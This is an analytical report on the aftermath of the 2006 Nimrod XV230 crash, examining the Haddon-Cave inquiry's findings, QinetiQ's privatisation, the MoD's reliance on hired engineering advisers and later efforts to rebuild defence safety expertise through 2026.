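The day after the inquiry reported, BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted "full responsibility" for failings in how the company had applied its internal procedures, and apologised unreservedly. It did not mention the inquiry's finding that BAE had deliberately withheld information from its customer.

BAE also said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The source of the fuel remains uncertain because enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave considered three possible sources, and the same duct ignited the fuel in all of them, so a safety case that dealt with the duct would have helped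 whichever was correct.

QinetiQ at first asked for time to study the findings. According to the company announcement *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, it then appointed a retired High Court judge to oversee an investigation and suspended the two employees Haddon-Cave had named, on full pay. Its chief executive stepped down the day after the inquiry reported. A spokesman told City A.M. that the change was unconnected and that the board had been planning the succession for over a year (*Qinetiq chief executive quits one day after critical RAF Nimrod crash report*).

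An anonymous critic in the forum thread *Haddon-Cave, Airworthiness, Sea King et al (merged)* partly defends QinetiQ. The critic says that in 1993 the MoD's test centre at Boscombe Down, which later became part of QinetiQ, called a new version of the Chinook helicopter "positively dangerous" and advised against releasing it to service, but officials ignored the advice. After that, QinetiQ's advisers might well have been unsure what their role was. This could explain why QinetiQ did not press its views on the Nimrod team, but not why its staff signed for reports they had not read.

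The MoD did not contest the inquiry's main findings. It had admitted in court papers in March 2009 that XV230 was not airworthy. On the day the inquiry reported, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again and said that Haddon-Cave had identified key areas "where we have failed in our duty", according to the Ministry of Defence.

Baber had given his own account at the inquest in 2008. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he accepted that there had been a mistake in the hazard assessment and said the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe if it had known then what it knew by the time of the inquest. The location of the duct, its temperature and the aircraft's history of leaks were all available in 2004, and the safety case was meant to bring such facts together, although hindsight does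 make one entry in a long list look more obvious than it was.

Baber also told Haddon-Cave that his superiors had at times supervised him too little. Lowe said he had kept only a "top level" eye on BAE's work, but Haddon-Cave rejected this and found that Lowe had been "very much hands-on". Some months before publication, Haddon-Cave had written to the people he expected to criticise so that they could reply.

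Other objections concern the inquiry's wider explanation. Hill argues in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* that the inquiry dates the start of the decline too late. Aerossurance, which is otherwise sympathetic, thinks Haddon-Cave did not properly justify listing "business principles" among the causes shared by the Nimrod accident and the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

### Expertise, time or neglect?

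Haddon-Cave held that the MoD's cuts and reorganisations were "a significant causal factor" in the accident. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he says they went some way towards explaining the failures of Baber and Eagles, "whilst not excusing" them. The cuts could have contributed to these failures by leaving the team with too little expertise or too little time. Alternatively, the people involved may simply have neglected the work because they believed the aircraft was safe anyway.

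The team had to cope with the savings, the reorganisation and two wars while keeping an old aircraft flying past its planned retirement. Haddon-Cave concluded that Baber and Eagles were to a significant extent preoccupied with the savings and changes, and gave the safety case less attention than they should have.

Lack of time better explains why senior officers did not study the analysis in depth than why nobody on the team read it carefully. At 20 pages an hour, one person could have read 2,000 pages of reports in 100 hours, or about three working weeks, and the project lasted four years. Counting the open hazards might have taken an afternoon. Baber also had time to promote the project. Haddon-Cave thought he was more interested in "trumpeting" the first safety case for an old aircraft than in whether its contents were correct.

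Something other than the MoD's cuts must explain much of BAE's and QinetiQ's behaviour. The DLO's savings targets did not apply to either company, yet BAE's managers passed off unfinished work as complete and QinetiQ's staff signed for reports they had not read. The companies may have been under commercial pressure of their own, and they may have learned that the MoD rarely checked.

The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" is the most likely explanation, because Haddon-Cave found that it was general among those involved. People who already believe an aircraft is safe are likely to treat its safety case as paperwork. The belief rested on the Nimrod's 30 years of service, which was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a certain kind of fire happens on average once every 300,000 flying hours, a fleet still has a 37 per cent chance of flying that long without one. The Nimrod's early years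 were also a poor guide to its later ones, since the aircraft was ageing and had not always refuelled in mid-air.

People who care a great deal about safety can still neglect to check something they feel sure of. The coroner at the inquest accused the MoD of a "cavalier approach to safety", but Haddon-Cave called the remark unjustified because he thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure.

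The table sets out which failures more engineers might have prevented.

| Failure | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Leaving the project to an inexperienced manager | Closer supervision by the senior officers already on the team |
| Leaving out crews and mechanics | Visits to the Nimrod base |
| Not properly appointing an independent safety adviser | Following the team's own plan |
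| Not noticing that 40 per cent of hazards were open | Reading the reports, or asking at the handover |
| QinetiQ's approval of the work | Reading the reports |
| Missing BAE's errors about the aircraft and its risks | Engineers who knew the aircraft and had time to check |
| Rating H73 as tolerable | An engineer who understood the fuel and hot-air systems, with advice from crews |
| Not connecting the burst duct in 2004 with H73 | Someone studying faults across the fleet |

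The first five needed diligence more than extra staff, while the last three, including the decision closest to the accident, needed engineering knowledge. The team eventually turned to the hazards that BAE had left open and still got H73 wrong, so reading the reports would not have been enough. A diligent reader with no engineering knowledge could have refused to accept the work until BAE finished it, but would then have had to rely on BAE to get the answer right.

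The cuts may have done more harm by removing the people who used to question the project teams. Under the old system, Baber would have had to defend the Nimrod's airworthiness to the Chief Engineer, who might well have asked how many hazards were open. An officer who expects that question has a strong reason to read the reports beforehand. The loss of the analysts who studied fault records also made it easier to keep believing the aircraft was safe, because nobody was counting the leaks.

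There are two reasons not to put too much weight on this. First, poor safety cases were common elsewhere, including on the railways, which had not been through the MoD's reorganisations. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled a railway inspector telling Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Second, the dangerous combination of fuel and heat had been in the Nimrod since 1989 at the latest, and the RAF's engineers did not remove it in the 1990s, when they still had a Chief Engineer, full audits and their own fault analysts.

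## Can hired advisers replace in-house expertise?

Organisations that run short of experts usually buy advice, and the MoD has relied heavily on bought advice since it sold most of its own research and test organisation. For example, the Nimrod team had an outside adviser, QinetiQ, whose staff signed for reports they had not read. QinetiQ's engineers had worked for the MoD until 2001.

### How the MoD sold its advisers

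In April 1995 the MoD combined its Defence Research Agency with about a dozen other science and technology offices to form the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), according to the National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007). DERA carried out research, ran test sites and advised the ministry on buying equipment. Its researchers worked on new technology, so they could help the MoD specify what it needed.

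Between 1992 and 1998 the MoD's research budget fell by more than 40 per cent after inflation, and DERA struggled to maintain the range and depth of its expertise. In 1997 its chief executive, Sir John Chisholm, proposed five options, and the 1998 defence review adopted the one that brought in private investors.

The MoD did not check the case for this option, even though the DERA managers who had prepared it might gain personally from a sale. It told the National Audit Office that it saw no reason to. The ministry therefore relied on its advisers for advice about their own future. When QinetiQ listed on the stock market in 2006, its ten most senior managers held shares worth £107 million, for which they had paid about £540,000. Chisholm, one of the ten, said he had warned that managers might make large returns if a private equity firm invested.

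The ministry first wanted to privatise nearly all of DERA. It scaled back the plan mainly because the US Department of Defense was worried about the parts that worked with foreign laboratories. Under the final plan, about a quarter of the staff stayed in government at the new Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), and the rest moved to QinetiQ on 1 July 2001. The House of Commons Defence Committee thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In February 2003 the Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, bought about a third of QinetiQ, which floated on the stock market three years later.

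The MoD decided what to keep based on how sensitive the work was, rather than on whether it needed the skills to judge its suppliers. QinetiQ took over Military Procurement Advice, a business that helped the ministry to specify equipment, along with the firing ranges, laboratories and instruments that the ministry used to test equipment. An intelligent customer needs to be able to do both, and the MoD now had to buy much of its help with them.

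Keeping DERA in government might have been worse, because its budget was shrinking and it could have gone on losing experts until there was little left to sell. The National Audit Office found that privatisation had made the business more viable, and that QinetiQ's staff resigned at a lower rate than staff at comparable employers. If experts stay at a company, the MOD can at least hire them as advisers.

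### What changes when an adviser becomes a supplier

DERA already earned nearly all its income from the MoD, but QinetiQ could also sell to the companies whose work it judged, or compete with them. Defence contractors had shared technical information freely with DERA, often without keeping records, because they saw it as an extension of the ministry. Before the split, officials had to sort through 148,000 records to decide which QinetiQ could keep. Contractors have good reason to share less with a possible competitor, which would make it harder for the adviser to give useful advice on their designs.

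The MoD set up the Compliance Regime to protect the advice. QinetiQ had to report every potential conflict of interest and propose a "firewall", which usually meant separate teams, computer systems and files. If a firewall could not solve the problem and nobody else could give the advice, the MoD could make QinetiQ withdraw its bid to supply the equipment.

QinetiQ reported more than 310 potential conflicts of interest between June 2001 and June 2006. The MoD required a firewall in 43 per cent of them and saw no conflict in 36 per cent, and QinetiQ dropped the work in the other 21 per cent. The National Audit Office said the system appeared to be working, but noted that the only independent check on the firewalls was by a committee of QinetiQ's own board, which an MoD observer attended. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* warned in 2008 that conflicts could become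 more frequent and more serious. From April that year QinetiQ was free to manufacture defence equipment.

A firewall between two teams in one company has no effect on the pressures that every hired adviser faces from the customer, who sets the task, limits the hours and decides whether to renew the contract.

In the earlier example of the fuel pond, suppose the site hires an adviser for three days to check the method and arithmetic of the contractor's fire-risk analysis. The adviser correctly reports that there are no mistakes. But nobody has asked the adviser to visit the pump rooms, so the report doesn't mention the propped-open fire door or the sprinkler cable. An employee who walks past the door can report it the same afternoon without anyone amending a contract.

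The prospect of renewal discourages advisers from reporting unwelcome findings. If a contract brings an adviser's firm £200,000 a year, and a warning that delays the project raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 30 per cent, the warning costs the firm an expected £40,000 of next year's income. The firm loses nothing by staying silent unless there is an accident and someone traces it back to the review. An adviser paid by the day may instead be tempted to recommend further studies that the customer doesn't need.

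Employees are under pressure too, since their managers control their careers. The RAF dealt with this in the 1990s by having its airworthiness auditors report to a senior officer above the project teams. A ministry could protect hired auditors in a similar way by having someone other than the project manager choose them, pay them and receive their reports.

### "Independent" advice in 2002

On 23 December 2002, three weeks after the MoD signed the agreement to sell part of QinetiQ to Carlyle, Advantage Technical Consulting delivered its review of equipment safety, which Haddon-Cave quotes in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*. Advantage wanted the people who checked that equipment was safe to be separate from the people responsible for making it safe. It found that the MoD applied this principle inconsistently and often did not clearly separate advice from checking.

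The people Advantage asked disagreed on whether the "A" in ISA, the abbreviation for the independent safety role, stood for adviser, assessor, assurer or auditor. The degree of independence also varied, as did the rules on whether a project needed an ISA at all. Advantage concluded that these differences made the checks less valuable to the senior boards that relied on them, and recommended a clear policy on what the role was for.

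It thought the inconsistencies were "largely resource driven". A project team with little money can meet a loosely worded requirement by hiring an adviser for a few days, and a board that later reads "independently reviewed" will not know how limited the review was. The confusion over QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod was an example of the same problem.

The aircraft teams could get little help inside the ministry. Haddon-Cave describes an engineering policy branch with three people working on airworthiness, one of whom, a major, advised the teams on safety cases. The teams were supposed to recruit and train their own specialists. Haddon-Cave also doubted that any outside firm knew enough to replace the analysts of aircraft faults whom the Defence Logistics Organisation had lost.

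### How DE&S buys engineering today

Until 2018, DE&S teams held a separate competition for each piece of technical support. DE&S now buys most of it through a single arrangement, the Engineering Delivery Partner. *The Engineering Delivery Partner Agreement* (Ministry of Defence, 2018) is a contract between the Defence Secretary and QinetiQ, which leads a group of companies called the Aurora Engineering Partnership. The group at first included two other engineering firms, Atkins (now AtkinsRéalis) and BMT.

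A project team tells the Aurora Engineering Partnership what it needs. Aurora runs any competition among its network of suppliers and returns one priced proposal. This is quicker for the team, and the average time from first contact to contract fell from 90 working days to 50 over three years, according to Aurora's *Engineering Delivery Partner Annual Review 2024* (2024). But a customer also learns what good work looks like and what it costs by comparing rival bids, and under this arrangement Aurora does most of the comparing.

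By the end of 2024, Aurora had carried out nearly 2,000 tasks worth almost £2 billion. In 2024 it also placed 225 specialists, some of them working on safety, in its customers' teams in groups of up to 30. Other parts of defence have also begun using Aurora, and DE&S's share of the contracted value fell from 88 per cent in the first year to 54 per cent in the sixth.

Aurora also works for the Defence Safety Authority, a newer customer, and helped its maritime regulator write the first guide to regulating autonomous vessels. The same group of companies advises project teams on safety and helps to write the rules those teams must follow. Different people may do the two jobs, but if they overlook the same problem, either customer would find it hard to notice.

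The contract divides the work into four "modes". The last column below sets out what each seems to demand of the customer.

| Mode | What the MoD buys | What the MoD must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who work in its teams | Direct them day by day and judge their competence |
| 2 | Short tasks at a fixed price | Specify each task and check the result |
| 3 | A long programme of tasks at a fixed price | Judge whether the programme contains the right tasks |
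| 4 | A long-term outcome, with a fee that depends on success | Tell whether the contractor has really achieved the outcome |

The contract schedule *Governance and Contract Management* makes Aurora's programme lead responsible for moving work to the highest possible mode. By the sixth year, Mode 3 accounted for 62 per cent. Long programmes save effort and let a contractor plan and train people. They also move decisions about what work is necessary further from the MoD's engineers, as the Astute contract did on a much larger scale.

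### Safeguards and results

Before a specialist joins an MoD team under Mode 1, the ministry checks their CV against the job, and the paperwork must record a completed check for conflicts of interest. The MoD chairs the senior committee that oversees the arrangement and co-chairs the two boards below it. It may inspect Aurora's records and, once a year, audit how fairly Aurora distributes work among suppliers. QinetiQ says the government also holds a special share in the company, and that this share supports rules requiring it to be impartial and avoid conflicts of interest in its defence work.

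These safeguards deal mostly with fairness, money and loyalty. The contractor's own system of design review and technical assurance covers the quality of the engineering. Under the schedule, the contractor also has no liability if the MoD uses its work for a purpose other than the intended one. A team that commissions a study of one hazard and later cites it as evidence about another therefore bears the risk, and it needs an engineer to notice that the study was not designed for the second hazard.

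The Aurora Engineering Partnership reports that in its sixth year customers judged 99.24 per cent of its outputs to be right first time, 97.24 per cent arrived on time or early, and savings came to £49 million. These figures come from the partnership's own review, not an outside auditor. The punctuality figure is probably the most reliable, because anyone can check a delivery date. The savings figure is meaningful only if the MoD knew what the work should have cost. Customers would accept nearly everything if the work were very good, but also if they could not tell good work from bad. Outside specialists could test quality better by re-examining a random sample of accepted safety studies and counting the serious errors.

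The partnership has kept growing. Two more engineering firms, Frazer-Nash and KBR, joined in September 2025, according to QinetiQ's *Engineering partnership strengthened to boost UK defence productivity*. By 2026 it had more than 380 companies and supported over 3,000 jobs, according to DE&S's *Typhoon Fleet Strengthened with £205M Engineering Delivery Partnership Contract*. The £205M contract extends QinetiQ's support for the Typhoon, the RAF's main fighter, by five years and includes advice on airworthiness and safety. QinetiQ has worked on the Typhoon since the programme began, so it probably knows things about the aircraft that few people in the MoD know.

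The outside workforce is now almost as large as DE&S's own engineering function, which has about 3,400 people. That ratio looks comfortable if most of the 3,400 can judge technical work, but they also have many contracts to cover. DE&S managed 2,727 contracts in the year to March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025), so the function has a little over one person per contract. Many contracts must need very little engineering judgement, while a few, such as those for a new aircraft, need a great deal.

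### Does it take an expert to hire an expert?

A customer who cannot judge an engineering report can pay an adviser to judge it, but still has to choose the adviser, decide what to ask and understand the answer. Each of these takes some of the knowledge the customer lacks. Hiring a second adviser to check the first seems to repeat the problem.

A second adviser can help even a customer with no expertise. Suppose half of all advisers are good and catch 80 per cent of serious flaws, while the rest catch 10 per cent. A customer who picks one at random has a 45 per cent chance of hearing about a given serious flaw. If the customer picks two independently, the chance rises to about 70 per cent. The improvement is smaller if both advisers trained in the same place and make the same assumptions. If one reports a flaw and the other, backed by the contractor, denies it, the customer has to decide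 who is right. A customer with no expertise can always believe the warning, but will then pay for many false alarms and may soon start ignoring warnings.

The two sales of QinetiQ's shares offer evidence on both sides of the question, although the advisers were bankers rather than engineers. In 2002 the MoD's main financial adviser, UBS Warburg, was to receive a percentage of the proceeds on top of its monthly fee. The ministry chose Carlyle as its preferred buyer before settling the terms of a 25-year contract for QinetiQ to run the test ranges. It had not properly valued that contract. When Carlyle used the contract to argue for a lower price, the MoD accepted a £30 million reduction in QinetiQ's value, which the National Audit Office considered insufficiently justified. The ministry also let Carlyle design the managers' share scheme without taking specialist advice. According to the Public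 Accounts Committee, the auditors estimated that taxpayers could have received £90 million more from the privatisation. The MoD and UBS Warburg rejected much of the auditors' analysis.

The Shareholder Executive, a new government body that specialised in managing publicly owned businesses, helped the MoD with QinetiQ's flotation in 2006. It seconded one person to the ministry, which also kept on its team people who had helped create the company. Three banks ran the sale for a commission. Because a bank that earns commission has an interest in the form of the sale, the sellers paid a fourth bank a fixed fee to criticise the others' advice. The Public Accounts Committee thought the MoD had conducted the flotation well and made good use of the Shareholder Executive's expertise.

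The stock market was much stronger in 2006, so the higher price proves little. The MoD's behaviour is better evidence, because with a handful of knowledgeable people it saw where its advisers' interests lay and arranged for someone to challenge their advice. But a share sale is an easier test than a safety case, since trading soon shows whether the shares were priced well.

### When a small core is enough

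A few experts can direct many outsiders because judging analysis usually takes much less time than producing it. Suppose each of 20 in-house specialists spends half the week on original analysis to keep up their skills, and supervising one outside engineer takes a twentieth of a specialist's week. Each specialist can then supervise ten engineers, and all 20 can supervise 200. If the ministry cuts the specialists to ten but keeps all 200 engineers, supervision will fill the specialists' whole week. They will still be able to judge the work at first, but they will have no time for the analysis that maintains their expertise.

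The in-house core also has to cover every field in which a mistake could kill people, since even the best fire specialist might have missed the sprinkler cable at the fuel pond. Its members need to write the questions themselves, see the original evidence as well as the adviser's summary, and talk directly to the people who did the analysis. They must have the authority to reject the work, even when that delays the project.

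The MoD gains little from being able to reject a contractor's work if nobody else can do it. The Public Accounts Committee found that no other supplier could provide the test services QinetiQ had taken over. Because QinetiQ had no competitor, the National Audit Office advised the MoD to judge its prices against the company's own past performance and the cost of similar work abroad. It also said the MoD needed to act as an "intelligent customer" to secure the savings it expected. QinetiQ's *FY26 Group Performance* (2026) announced a £1.7 billion extension of the contract to 2033.

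Finally, the core staff need successors, who will be hard to train if outsiders do all the interesting work. ONR lets a nuclear site count embedded contractors as part of its core only if the site can show that it will still have enough competent people when they leave. The 225 specialists whom Aurora placed in MoD and other defence teams in 2024 gained experience there that their employers can later charge the ministry for.

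## What did the MoD do to regain its expertise after 2009?

In October 2009 two independent reviewers gave the MoD conflicting advice on how to improve. Haddon-Cave, who published his Nimrod inquiry that month, wanted the ministry to strengthen its own engineering staff. Bernard Gray, who had just reviewed how the ministry bought equipment, thought much of the talent it needed could come only from the private sector.

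### Two reviews of the same ministry

Haddon-Cave began from the view that "People deliver Airworthiness", as BAFF quotes him. He listed ten weaknesses in how the MoD managed its people and called for a new personnel strategy to address each one. For example, engineers did not need professional status, too few people had trained as safety engineers, and postings lasted only two years. The Nimrod team spent four years on its safety case, so an officer on a two-year posting would have seen at most half of the work.

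Gray proposed that the government should keep ownership of DE&S but pay a company to run it. Soon after Gray's and Haddon-Cave's reports came out, Trevor Taylor compared them for RUSI in *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*. Both reviewers thought the MoD had committed to more than it could afford. Gray wanted stronger project teams and more power for finance officials, and scarcely mentioned safety. Haddon-Cave thought the emphasis on projects had led the ministry to neglect safety, and doubted that outsourcing was good for the ministry's judgement.

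The same facts could support both remedies because they showed that the MoD lacked skilled people, but not where it should get them. Suppose a project team needs ten experienced engineers and can hire only six, because companies pay £15,000 a year more. Gray would let a company run the team, since a company can match those salaries. Haddon-Cave would make the MoD a better employer so that it could fill the other four posts itself.

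Each remedy left a problem unsolved. If a company ran DE&S, the ministry would need an intelligent customer for its own buying organisation. Haddon-Cave's strategy needed money, which the Treasury controlled. Taylor supposed the Treasury had received Haddon-Cave's report coldly, and predicted that the report would strengthen the RAF's safety arrangements but do little to weaken the government's commitment to projects and outsourcing.

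### Stronger regulators

Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for all aspects of airworthiness, covering the three services and DE&S. The Defence Secretary agreed in principle in 2009, with one adjustment to the arrangements for releasing aircraft to service, according to the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*. The MAA opened in April 2010.

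The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) gave the ministry people whose main job was to question how others kept aircraft safe. The ministry had lost most of its senior staff for this work after 1998. Project teams now faced more demanding scrutiny but gained no extra engineers of their own. The MAA also needed experienced aviation engineers, and it probably recruited many of them from the same small pool as the project teams.

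In 2015, the Defence Safety Authority (DSA) extended the arrangement to ships, land equipment and other fields. It was largely a merger of existing regulators, so it probably did more to raise their rank and independence than to increase the number of experts.

Some evidence suggests that regulation helped aviation. In its report for the year to March 2026, the Defence Safety Authority (DSA) rated the RAF's safety management "moderate", the second-highest of its four grades, and noted particular strengths in aviation. It rated the navy, the army and DE&S "limited", one grade lower. Military aviation had its own strong regulator, the MAA, five years before the DSA existed. But aviation also had a longer tradition of formal airworthiness rules, so the MAA may not explain all of the difference.

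The regulators are short of staff too. The DSA's fire safety regulator had vacant posts in 2025–26. The spread of small drones has brought many units under aviation rules for the first time. The DSA said this was putting disproportionate pressure on regulators because the units had few mature checks of their own.

A year earlier, the Defence Safety Authority's *DSA Annual Assurance Report April 2024* (2025) described similar problems among the people who set standards and issue certificates. The Naval Authority, which certifies the ministry's ships, had fallen behind after staff left and projects made requests at short notice. Elsewhere, officials had prioritised certification over policy work, which delayed revisions to defence standards and airworthiness manuals. The head office safety policy team was also short of staff. An organisation can run like this for a few years, but its engineers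 will gradually end up using out-of-date standards.

### From a contractor-run agency to freedom over pay

The government had rejected Gray's plan for a contractor-run DE&S by the time Taylor wrote about it. After Gray became head of DE&S in 2011, the government revived the idea and invited companies to compete for the contract. By late 2013 only one bidder remained, and in December the government abandoned the competition.

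As a compromise, the MoD made DE&S an executive agency, a part of the ministry with its own chief executive and board, in April 2014. According to DE&S's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the Treasury and the Cabinet Office let the agency manage its workforce outside normal government rules so that it could attract and keep the people it needed. In effect, the government accepted Gray's view that civil service pay was part of the problem, and Haddon-Cave's view that the ministry should employ the experts itself.

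These freedoms could help DE&S compete for engineers, but they did nothing for the teams elsewhere in defence that operate or regulate equipment. If DE&S raises its salaries, it may attract engineers from those teams, which would leave the ministry as a whole no better off.

Nine years later, DE&S's pay for lawyers and commercial staff still compared unfavourably with private firms', according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *It is broke — and it’s time to fix it* (2023), which also found that 10.7 per cent of DE&S staff had left in 2021–22. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to leave, 57 per cent of the original staff will remain after five years and about a third after ten. The departure rate covers the whole organisation, and the rate for engineers may be higher or lower.

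### Competence before authority

DE&S now requires an assessment of a person's competence before it issues a letter of delegation. Its rule about chartered engineers in the top tier also addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint about professional status. A competence assessment might have stopped the Nimrod team from giving the safety case to an inexperienced manager, if the requirement had applied that far down the team.

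The people who rely on the signature, such as the aircrew and the duty holder, benefit most. But an assessment can only identify competent people. If DE&S has ten posts that carry safety authority and seven people who pass, it can leave three posts empty, relax the standard, or give some of the seven a second post.

The DSA found in 2026 that some posts in defence organisations were empty, some were filled by "under-qualified personnel", and some organisations relied too heavily on a single expert. It also found that competence, resources and training were still among the weaker parts of DE&S's safety management. It otherwise rated the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) well, but found inconsistent letters of delegation there.

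### The Defence Committee's inquiry of 2023

The Defence Committee spent six months examining DE&S in 2023 and concluded that the whole procurement system was "broken". MPs criticised its bureaucracy, its poor accountability and its inconsistent approach to safety. Most of their detailed findings on skills concerned lawyers, commercial staff and programme leaders, so the inquiry provides less evidence about engineering than its overall conclusion suggests.

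Witnesses disagreed about the quality of the staff. Air Chief Marshal Sir Stephen Hillier, a former head of the RAF who had also sat on DE&S's board, was asked whether DE&S acted as a "critical friend" to the services, and his short answer was yes (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Two weeks later, Dominic Nicholls, a defence journalist, told the committee that "the wrong people are in the wrong posts". He had also heard that DE&S had lost many of the junior officers who brought the users' view into its daily work, but called this evidence anecdotal.

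The armed services set the requirements for new equipment, and DE&S had no formal part in the process. Its chief executive, Andy Start, said it gave advice "when we have been asked". DE&S employed the people most likely to know whether a requirement was realistic, but the services could set one without consulting them. The French procurement agency gets involved much earlier, and the committee thought this helped France buy equipment more quickly.

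MPs were also impressed by Israel, whose procurement directorate employs only about 300 people. The comparison is not quite fair, because DE&S also runs munitions depots, the forces' post office and much of the support for equipment in service, while Israel leaves support to contractors and its armed forces. Israel's example suggests that a small group can direct a lot of buying if its members are good enough. It is much weaker evidence that DE&S could shrink safely, because MPs did not examine how well Israel's buyers judge safety cases.

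The committee made several recommendations about people:

| What the committee wanted | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| More use of outside contract lawyers | DE&S could already hire them, but spending on outside help needed control; recruiting and keeping good commercial staff was the priority |
| Programme heads who stay for at least five years | Agreed that continuity mattered, but had no formal way to hold people in post; would look at pay and promotion |
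| Full-time heads for the largest programmes | Required at least half of their time, which four in five were giving |
| An early career path in procurement for military officers | Agreed, and was working with the services on it |
| DE&S to help set requirements from the start | Was developing a "Gateway" to bring in specialists at the start |

In its reply, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published that September, the government rejected the word "broken" and cited its rapid supply of equipment to Ukraine. That supply shows that the MoD can buy quickly when it has to, but it is weaker evidence of technical judgement, because much of what is bought in an emergency is equipment that someone else has already designed and tested.

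The reply also described two new safety teams. The army set up a Capability Safety Group in 2022 to bring more expertise to equipment safety, and the ministry's head office formed an Acquisition Safety Cell, which issued a new policy in July 2023. Problems with the army's Ajax armoured vehicle had exposed weaknesses in safety expertise close to the people who decide what to buy, and the two teams added capacity there.

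### Has the shortage eased?

Haddon-Cave's ten weaknesses are a useful checklist, although later evidence on some of them is thin. The Defence Safety Authority (DSA), which has seen more of the ministry's safety work than any other body, has repeatedly reported a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Its *DSA annual assurance report April 2022 to March 2023* (2023) named this shortage as one of the DSA's two greatest concerns. Its 2026 report called the shortage the "most significant and persistent constraint" on improvement.

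| Weakness that Haddon-Cave listed in 2009 | Later evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Undervaluing and dilution of engineers | The RAF was short of engineers and had too few experienced supervisors in 2025–26 | Defence Safety Authority |
| No requirement for professional status | Chartered status is now the rule for the top tier of safety authority in DE&S, with waivers | DE&S leaflet of 2024 |
| Decline as an intelligent customer | Organisations were less able to define what they needed and challenge suppliers in 2025–26 | Defence Safety Authority |
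| Rivalry between the services over jobs | One authority has regulated safety across the services since 2015 | MoD announcement of 2015 |
| Two-year postings | The government could not require programme heads to stay five years in 2023 | House of Commons Defence Committee |
| Constant renaming of posts | Most organisations in DE&S's parent group took new names in April 2026 | DE&S |
| People doing two jobs, and empty posts | Staff with two roles found it hard to manage both in 2024–25 | Defence Safety Authority |
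| Too few trained safety engineers | Defence was short of safety specialists and engineers in 2024–25 | Defence Safety Authority |
| Selfishness, and rewards and promotion for "change" | A quarter of DE&S's performance score for 2025–26 came under the heading "Benefits of DE&S Change" | DE&S |
| Too few people, and fading skills | Fragile staffing and limited recruitment were eroding institutional knowledge in 2025–26 | Defence Safety Authority |

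The clearest improvements are in rules and structures, which a ministry can change by issuing a document. The weaknesses caused by having too few experienced people largely remain. The DSA's evidence comes from inspections, investigations and the organisations' own assessments, so it shows where the shortages are better than it shows their size.

DE&S had 11,777 civilian and military staff in 2025–26, and an engineering function of about 3,400. It reported that its planned work exceeded its workforce's capacity by 14.3 per cent, against a target of 1 per cent. If staff worked only their normal hours, about an eighth of the planned work would not get done, and even competent engineers are of little use to the customer if they have no time to read safety reports.

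DE&S made visible progress on safety cases, which it assessed with a new tool that measures how mature each case is. At the start of the year it had assessed the cases for 43 of its 122 most important platforms and weapons systems, and by March 2026 it had assessed 117. The assessments should help managers find the weakest cases, which they could not do reliably when two-thirds had not been assessed. But the target counts completed assessments, so DE&S could meet it even if many of the safety cases were poor. The quality of each assessment also depends on the assessor's knowledge.

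The DSA's account of the same year was less encouraging. It praised DE&S for a new unified safety management system, which it thought might become a model for the rest of defence, and said the policies and controls were now largely in place. But in the organisations that buy and support equipment, it found "systemic safety-case and compliance weaknesses" in older and riskier equipment, and linked them partly to the shortage of people. It warned that the shortage was creating conditions in which "compliance is maintained on paper, but not in reality". In some parts of defence, the loss of key specialists had made internal checking unworkable.

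The number of fatal accidents in the armed forces is almost no help in judging whether someone has missed a flaw in the safety case for an aircraft or a ship. The DSA was investigating two confirmed safety-related deaths of service personnel from 2025–26, compared with three in each of the two previous years. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and they mostly reflect other activities, such as training and driving.

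The submarine service gives more reason for optimism. The DSA had raised significant concerns about the flotilla in its previous report, and it called the navy's response "first-class". After sustained pressure from regulators, leaders paid closer attention and the quality of the evidence improved. The nuclear bases at Clyde and Devonport were still short of qualified people, so better management had made up for only part of the shortage.

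### The reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

DE&S redesigned itself in 2024, before the ministry's latest reorganisation, and put staff with the same technical specialism into "skills groups", which lend people to projects according to priority. This partly reverses the 1998 move to project teams. Specialists should find it easier to learn from others in their field, and DE&S can move them to where they are needed most.

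But the transition took experts away from their work. Some experienced safety staff became "people coaches", who manage and develop the members of each skills group. According to the DSA, these moves and a temporary freeze on reassignments left short-term gaps in technical checking and in the oversight of contracts. Managers of maritime work lost control of their staff and budgets and struggled to keep enough qualified people. The Gateway that the government had promised MPs did not always send people to the most important tasks. DE&S later restored some senior safety posts, and the DSA expects the arrangements to improve.

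DE&S's staff were not happy with the changes. In the 2025 staff survey, scores fell in eight of nine areas, including leadership, managing change, and learning and development. But the redesign won a national award from the Association for Project Management, which praised its transformation of the organisation.

The wider reorganisation began on 1 April 2025, when the ministry created the National Armaments Director Group to bring together its work on science, buying, exports and support. DE&S joined it that day and completed the move a year later. Rupert Pearce became the permanent National Armaments Director in October 2025. The group could help the ministry use its experts better, because the scientists at Dstl and the engineers at DE&S now answer to the same person.

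Since 2006 the ministry's rules have required it to assess the effect on safety before a significant reorganisation. For this reform, officials began the assessment less than a month before the first phase was due to finish, too late to influence the main decisions. The DSA blamed staff turnover and a lack of resources in the team running it. The Ministry of Defence Police, a much smaller organisation, made a major change in April 2025 without a prior assessment, while its safety team was working at 40 per cent of capacity.

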